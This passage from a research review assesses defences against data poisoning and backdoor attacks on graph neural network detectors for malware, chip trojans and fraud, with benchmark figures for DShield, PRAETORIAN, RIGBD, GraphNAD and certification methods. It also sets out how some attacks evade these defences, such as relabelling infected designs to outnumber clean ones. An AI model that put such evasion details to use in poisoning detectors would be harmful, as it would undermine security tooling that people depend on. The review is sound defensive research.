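Hardware trojans have the most lasting consequences, but the attacks tested so far usually require whoever trains the model to be dishonest. Even if an attack is unlikely, the potential damage could justify precautions. If a trojan would cost a company $100 million in recalled chips, a one in 1,000 chance of missing it because of poisoning is an expected loss of $100,000.

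For intrusions, the second premise is the weakest, because the attacker has to reach the network while the detector is learning. Fraudsters can influence the training data far more easily, and companies report using GNNs most clearly for fraud. But an operator can often limit its losses from fraud by closing accounts once they are reported.

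## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A company that trains its own detector can defend it at more points than one that buys a finished model. Yang and colleagues note that a defender with full access can inspect the training data, examine the model's weights and retrain it. A defender who sees only the model's outputs can watch for odd predictions, run statistical tests and clean the inputs. Researchers have tested most defences for GNNs only on citation networks and other benchmarks, so the results are at best a rough guide to how well those defences would protect a malware or trojan detector.

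### Controlling the training data

The signed records and supplier certificates that the NSA recommends mainly require labour. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) describe some of their limits in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. A signature on a downloaded model shows who released it, but that model may have learned from the outputs of another, poisoned model. Standard controls also don't stop an insider or someone who impersonates a trusted supplier.

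Independent labels would make attacks like Bi-Iocane harder. A dataset builder can count related antivirus engines as one vote and have analysts check some files by hand. Random checks won't find much, though. If an attacker puts 100 mislabelled files into a set of 200,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of containing any of them. Analysts would do better to start with near-identical files that have conflicting labels, which Lan and colleagues suggest looking for.

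Holding back new samples gives other people time to correct mistakes. Esfandiari and colleagues describe an attack on datasets made from scheduled copies of Wikipedia. The attacker edits pages just before the copy is made, so the false text enters the dataset before volunteers can remove it. A dataset builder who waited a few weeks and used only the text that survived would avoid most of the false text. Malware would require a longer wait because antivirus verdicts can take a year to settle, and the detector would learn nothing from the newest malware during that time.

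Esfandiari and colleagues also propose a statistical test for poisoned data. It compares new data with earlier data from the same source, collected when the source was clean. They prove that effective poisoning must leave a detectable statistical difference, but they guarantee only that the test does better than guessing. On two image datasets, its error rates were within about a percentage point of the best existing method's, but they didn't test it on graphs. Malware and fraud also change without any poisoning, so a difference from the earlier data might be harmless.

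### Filtering links and nodes

GNNGuard, an early defence published in 2020, works during training by comparing the descriptions of linked nodes and giving less weight to messages between dissimilar ones. This suits citation networks, where papers mostly cite similar papers. In a circuit, an XOR gate may need to connect to an AND gate, so low similarity is a poor reason to distrust the link.

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* retested GNNGuard and three other defences alongside its own, PRAETORIAN. The tests used four backdoor attacks (random subgraphs, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA) on three citation networks and a network of Flickr images. The table gives averages over all 16 combinations of attack and network. A model trained on unpoisoned data had a clean accuracy of 69.5%.

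| Defence | Attack success rate | Poisoned or repaired model's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 67.9% |
| Removing links between dissimilar nodes | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| RIGBD | 55.4% | 66.4% |
| Removing outliers | 53.2% | 65.4% |
| GNNGuard | 35.1% | 66.4% |
| PRAETORIAN | 0.6% | 68.8% |

Individual results differ widely from the averages. GNNGuard cut UGBA's success rate to 13% on Cora and 8% on PubMed, but left it at about 98% on the two larger graphs. Removing outliers stopped GTA completely on OGB-arxiv, but clean accuracy fell from 63% to 39%. Both filters were applied only during training. They can also remove triggers from new inputs, so the comparison may understate how well they work.

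### DShield: comparing two views of the same data

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *DShield*, look for two signs of poisoning. If an attacker has changed a node's label, its features and links usually still resemble those of its original class. If the attacker has kept the label and altered the features, a poisoned network relies unusually heavily on the altered ones. DShield works in seven steps:

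1. It trains an ordinary GNN on the suspect data, labels included. This model contains the backdoor.
2. It trains a second GNN without the labels. As in MirGuard, the network learns to describe two altered copies of a graph in similar ways. It also learns to reconstruct hidden features.
3. For every pair of nodes with the same label, it measures how far apart their descriptions are in each model. A pair that is close together in the first model and far apart in the second is suspicious, because only the label seems to connect the two nodes.
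4. It works out which features the first model relied on for each node, compares these between nodes, and combines the result with the distances from step 3.
5. It groups the nodes under each label. It treats the largest group as normal and the rest as suspects.
6. It finds the label whose suspects differ most from its normal nodes. That is probably the attacker's target class. Suspects under other labels go back into the training data, which avoids wasting good examples.
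7. It trains a final model to classify the normal nodes correctly and to avoid giving the poisoned nodes the attacker's label.

The calculation in step 3 is

$$D = \max(D_{\text{without labels}} - D_{\text{with labels}},\ 0)$$

If two nodes are 2 apart in the model trained with labels and 9 apart in the one trained without them, $D$ is 7. If the distances are swapped, $D$ is 0.

On the Cora dataset, with ten poisoned nodes, the DShield defence reduced the UGBA attack's success rate from 97.5% to 1.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 82.2%. Against GCBA, an attack that changes no labels, it reduced the success rate from 81.7% to 1.1%, but clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

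Results look worse on PubMed, where random subgraphs still succeeded 35.9% of the time and the success rate of an attack called TRAP fell only from 48.3% to 45.8%. But PubMed has just three classes, and a trigger can mislead a model that has no backdoor. In four of five later tests on PubMed, models trained without triggers still gave the attacker's class to 38–40% of the targets. Most of the remaining successes may therefore be evasion, which cleaning the training data can't prevent. On OGB-arxiv, an attack that uses a single node as its trigger still succeeded 35.7% of the time.

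DShield took about a minute on Cora and three on PubMed, compared with about a second for the simple filters. A faster version took 18 seconds on Cora and 46 on PubMed. These delays would hardly matter to a company that retrains once a week.

Trojan and malware detectors often classify whole graphs, so Yu and colleagues' tests of a version of the defence for that task are more relevant here. On PROTEINS, a collection of 1,113 protein graphs, the defence cut the success rates of three attacks from at least 99% to between 0% and 4.3%. Accuracy on clean graphs fell by about two percentage points in one test and rose in the other two.

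DShield assumes that attackers have poisoned at most half of the examples under any label, which may be false for a small trojan dataset. If a fifth of 24 training designs were clean, the same proportion as in PoisonedGNN's test sets, there would be about five. An attacker who relabelled six infected designs as "clean" would then outnumber them, and DShield could treat the infected designs as the normal ones.

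### Why deleting the triggers isn't enough

*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents RIGBD, which relies on the fact that a poisoned node's classification often depends on the link to its trigger. RIGBD repeatedly removes random links and measures how much each node's classification changes. If every round removes half the links, the trigger's link will be missing in about half the rounds, and in those rounds the poisoned node's result should change sharply. An ordinary node's result should change less because it usually has several neighbours that point to the same class.

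Deleting the triggers and retraining did not fully stop the DPGBA attack. The researchers removed every DPGBA trigger from Cora's training data and trained a new network, but triggers added to test nodes still worked 34.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing among seven classes. DPGBA's triggers imitate the target class's usual neighbours, so even a clean network can respond to them. RIGBD therefore trains the final model to be less confident in the target class when it processes the poisoned nodes.

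PRAETORIAN relies on a similar final step. Its search starts from the idea that a trigger must influence its target strongly enough to change the verdict. The attacker can use several trigger nodes that work together, or a few that are very influential individually. PRAETORIAN gives every node two scores:

- It hides the node's features and has a network reconstruct them from the surrounding nodes. Nodes from the same trigger tend to be unusually easy to reconstruct.
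- It hides the node's features again and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours change.

Each score misses some attacks. On OGB-arxiv, the GTA attack still succeeded 96% of the time when the defence used only the first score, and the UGBA attack succeeded 99% of the time when the defence used only the second. With both scores, PRAETORIAN found 91% of trigger nodes on average, and nearly 99% of the nodes it flagged were triggers. But attacks still succeeded 66% of the time when the researchers only deleted the flagged nodes and retrained the model. The rate fell to almost zero when they also trained the model not to associate those nodes with the attacker's label.

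Triggers made only of altered features are harder to find by examining links, since the attacker adds no nodes or links. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* covers both these triggers and added subgraphs. In *LoSplit*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead examined training and found that the loss on poisoned nodes levels off early with both kinds of trigger. Yu and colleagues had doubted that this pattern, known from images, would carry over to graphs, and a defence based on it left UGBA at 97.4% in their tests on Cora. LoSplit also uses a drift in the losses that is consistent within a class, so the timing alone may be too weak a sign to identify poisoned nodes.

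### Repairing a model after training

A company that bought a poisoned model may not have the data behind it. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples known to be clean. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, measured how many examples this takes. They used GTA to plant a backdoor in three kinds of GNN trained on PROTEINS. The attack success rate averaged 93.9% before the repair. The table gives the rate afterwards:

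| Clean data used | Graph convolutional network | Graph attention network | Graph isomorphism network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 86% | 42% |
| 10% | 80% | 63% | 36% |
| 15% | 72% | 58% | 27% |
| 20% | 63% | 39% | 23% |

Even after repair with 20% of the data, the backdoor in the graph convolutional network still worked most of the time. Repair removed the backdoor from the graph isomorphism network more easily, but that network's clean accuracy was 70% when the repair used the most data and 60% when it used the least. Before repair, the three networks' clean accuracy averaged 74%.

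Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose GraphNAD, which fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned model and uses it as a teacher. GraphNAD then trains each layer of the original model to respond to the same parts of a graph as the teacher's layer does, and to match how these responses change from one layer to the next. The researchers report that 3% of the clean data was enough to bring the attack's success rate below 5%, while accuracy fell by at most five points. When the clean examples came from a different public dataset, the attack's success rate was still below 10%.

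The work of verifying 3 per cent of a dataset depends on the dataset's size. For a malware set the size of Bi-Iocane's, with 241,070 files, it would mean checking about 7,200 files, which would take an analyst 1,200 hours at ten minutes each. For a set of 29 chip designs, it would mean checking a single design, which could hardly represent both infected and clean circuits. The researchers tested four general-purpose datasets.

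*DMGNN* searches for the trigger by looking for the smallest part of a graph whose removal changes the predicted class, since removing a trigger should restore the original answer. Several parts may qualify, so a second step selects the one that best matches a trigger and deletes it. The paper reports an attack success rate of 5%, with accuracy falling by no more than 3.5%. In a trojan detector, the smallest part whose removal changes "infected" to "clean" may be the trojan itself, so a tool that deleted it automatically could destroy the evidence.

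For chip designs, the simplification step that removes PoisonedGNN's trigger takes less effort. A malware analyst could also delete calls that do nothing, but it is harder to prove that a call in a large program does nothing than that two inverters cancel out.

### Checks while the detector is in use

Adding a different kind of detector can catch some of what a poisoned GNN misses, if the second detector doesn't learn from the same labels, but it will also produce its own false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of a million harmless files a day, analysts could have up to 2,000 false alarms to review daily. At five minutes each, reviewing 2,000 would be full-time work for about 21 people.

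Analysts who review only alarms won't see the files that a poisoned detector has cleared. They could instead compare the newly trained model with its predecessor and examine the files on which the two disagree. If the new model clears 50 similar programs that the old one flagged, analysts should find out why. This comparison won't help if the old model has the same backdoor.

Rollback means returning to an earlier model once somebody discovers the poisoning. The owner needs to have kept that model and a record of when each training example arrived. An older malware detector may not be much worse, since Hi-GNN's results declined only slightly over several years. A chip company can restore its old detector just as easily, but that won't fix chips it has already made.

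### Proving that a verdict can't change

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular prediction. This includes attacks that nobody has invented yet.

One way to get a certificate is to split the training data among separate models that vote. Suppose a company divides 10,000 programs into 51 groups, using a fixed rule based on each file's contents, and trains one model per group. For a new file, 40 models vote "malicious" and 11 vote "harmless". Each program an attacker adds to the training data enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Fourteen added programs could at worst narrow the result to 26 to 25, still "malicious", but a fifteenth could reverse it. If the original vote had been 27 to 24, the certificate would cover only one added program.

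The budget of 14 would cover an attacker who added five mislabelled copies of one target, the smallest number per target that Yang, Wang and colleagues used in the Bi-Iocane experiments. It wouldn't cover 100 copies, and voting by separately trained models gave MalGraph only modest protection against their strongest attack. The defence also reduces accuracy, because each model learns from only about 196 programs. Every new file needs 51 predictions. The certificate guarantees only that the poison didn't change the verdict, which could be wrong even without poisoning.

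Splitting works for programs or chip designs because each is a separate graph. In a payment network, one false account can affect its neighbours in several groups. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, list several voting certificates, none of which applies to node classification. Their own method, QPCert, does. It assumes that the attacker controls a share $\epsilon$ of the nodes and can change each one's features by at most $\delta$:

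$$\lVert \tilde{x}_i - x_i \rVert_p \leq \delta$$

Here $x_i$ is the original list of features, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the altered one, and $p$ determines how the method measures the distance between them. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can also alter the features of the node he wants misclassified.

QPCert then looks for the worst change within this budget. If the node's class stays the same after retraining with that change, the verdict is certified. An exact search would run into the two-level problem described earlier. Gosch and colleagues avoid this with a mathematical description of how an extremely wide network trains, which reduces the two levels to one problem that standard optimisation software can solve. The proof is exact for an infinitely wide network, but for a finite one it holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough.

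The calculation grows with the number of labelled examples, so the method suits networks with few labels. A fraud team with a few dozen confirmed cases might be able to use it, but hundreds of thousands of labelled programs would be far too many. The budget also excludes new links, new nodes and false labels. It would cover a fraudster who slightly altered the recorded details of his own accounts, but not UGBA, which attaches new nodes. Gosch and colleagues list one other poisoning certificate for node classification, which covers attackers who add nodes but gives a probabilistic guarantee.

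*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) deals with false labels, using the same description of wide networks. It cites an earlier experiment in which changing one label reduced a graph convolutional network's accuracy by over 17% on a small citation network. Neither certificate covers an attacker who changes both features and labels, as in most of the backdoors described earlier.

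### Attackers who know the defence

Defences without a certificate need to be tested against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. Mujkanovic and colleagues found in 2022 that many GNN defences that had done well against generic attacks fail such tests. Earlier filters likewise failed against the UGBA and DPGBA attacks.

Some newer defences have passed adaptive tests, but their own developers designed those tests. Yu and colleagues tried five adaptive attacks on DShield. Three combined two existing attacks, and the other two made triggers designed to escape DShield's comparison. On Cora, every success rate was below 9%. On PubMed, the highest was 32.6%, below the 40.2% that the same attack achieved without any poisoned training data. Under that attack, clean accuracy with DShield fell by seven points on Cora and six on PubMed. The attackers knew how DShield worked but not its models'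 weights, and Yu and colleagues believe this gap in the attackers' knowledge helped the defence.

PRAETORIAN's hardest test used single-node triggers attached only to nodes that already belonged to the target class, which left the defence little to detect. The attack succeeded at most 18.1% of the time with the defence, but it was already weak without it, succeeding 53.7% of the time in the same setting. In another test, the attacker added noise to the triggers and poisoned more nodes. Reaching 80% success required at least 80 poisoned nodes or a very large trigger, and clean accuracy then fell by at least 10%, a drop the model's owner would have a fair chance of noticing.

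A defence can perform much worse when other teams test it. RIGBD's developers reported that it greatly reduced attack success, but attacks still succeeded 55% of the time when the team behind PRAETORIAN, a competing defence, tested it. That team may not have found RIGBD's best settings, so the true figure could be lower.

Even the simplest filter, which removes links between dissimilar nodes, has produced conflicting results. Three papers tested it against UGBA on Cora, each with ten poisoned nodes. The attack success rate was 98.9% in Dai and colleagues' experiments, 94.3% in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* and 54.5% in Yu and colleagues'. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers, ran over 3,000 experiments and found that the measured effectiveness of defences for image models also varied substantially with the test conditions.

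The few tests on security data are also less encouraging than those on benchmarks. Filtering only slightly weakened Bi-Iocane, retraining didn't reliably stop PoisonedGNN, and MirGuard's better results were against random changes. Bi-Iocane's poisoned files are mislabelled but contain no trigger, so RIGBD and PRAETORIAN would have no trigger to find. DShield might do better, because a model trained without labels should still group a mislabelled virus with other viruses, but Yu and colleagues did not test it on malware.
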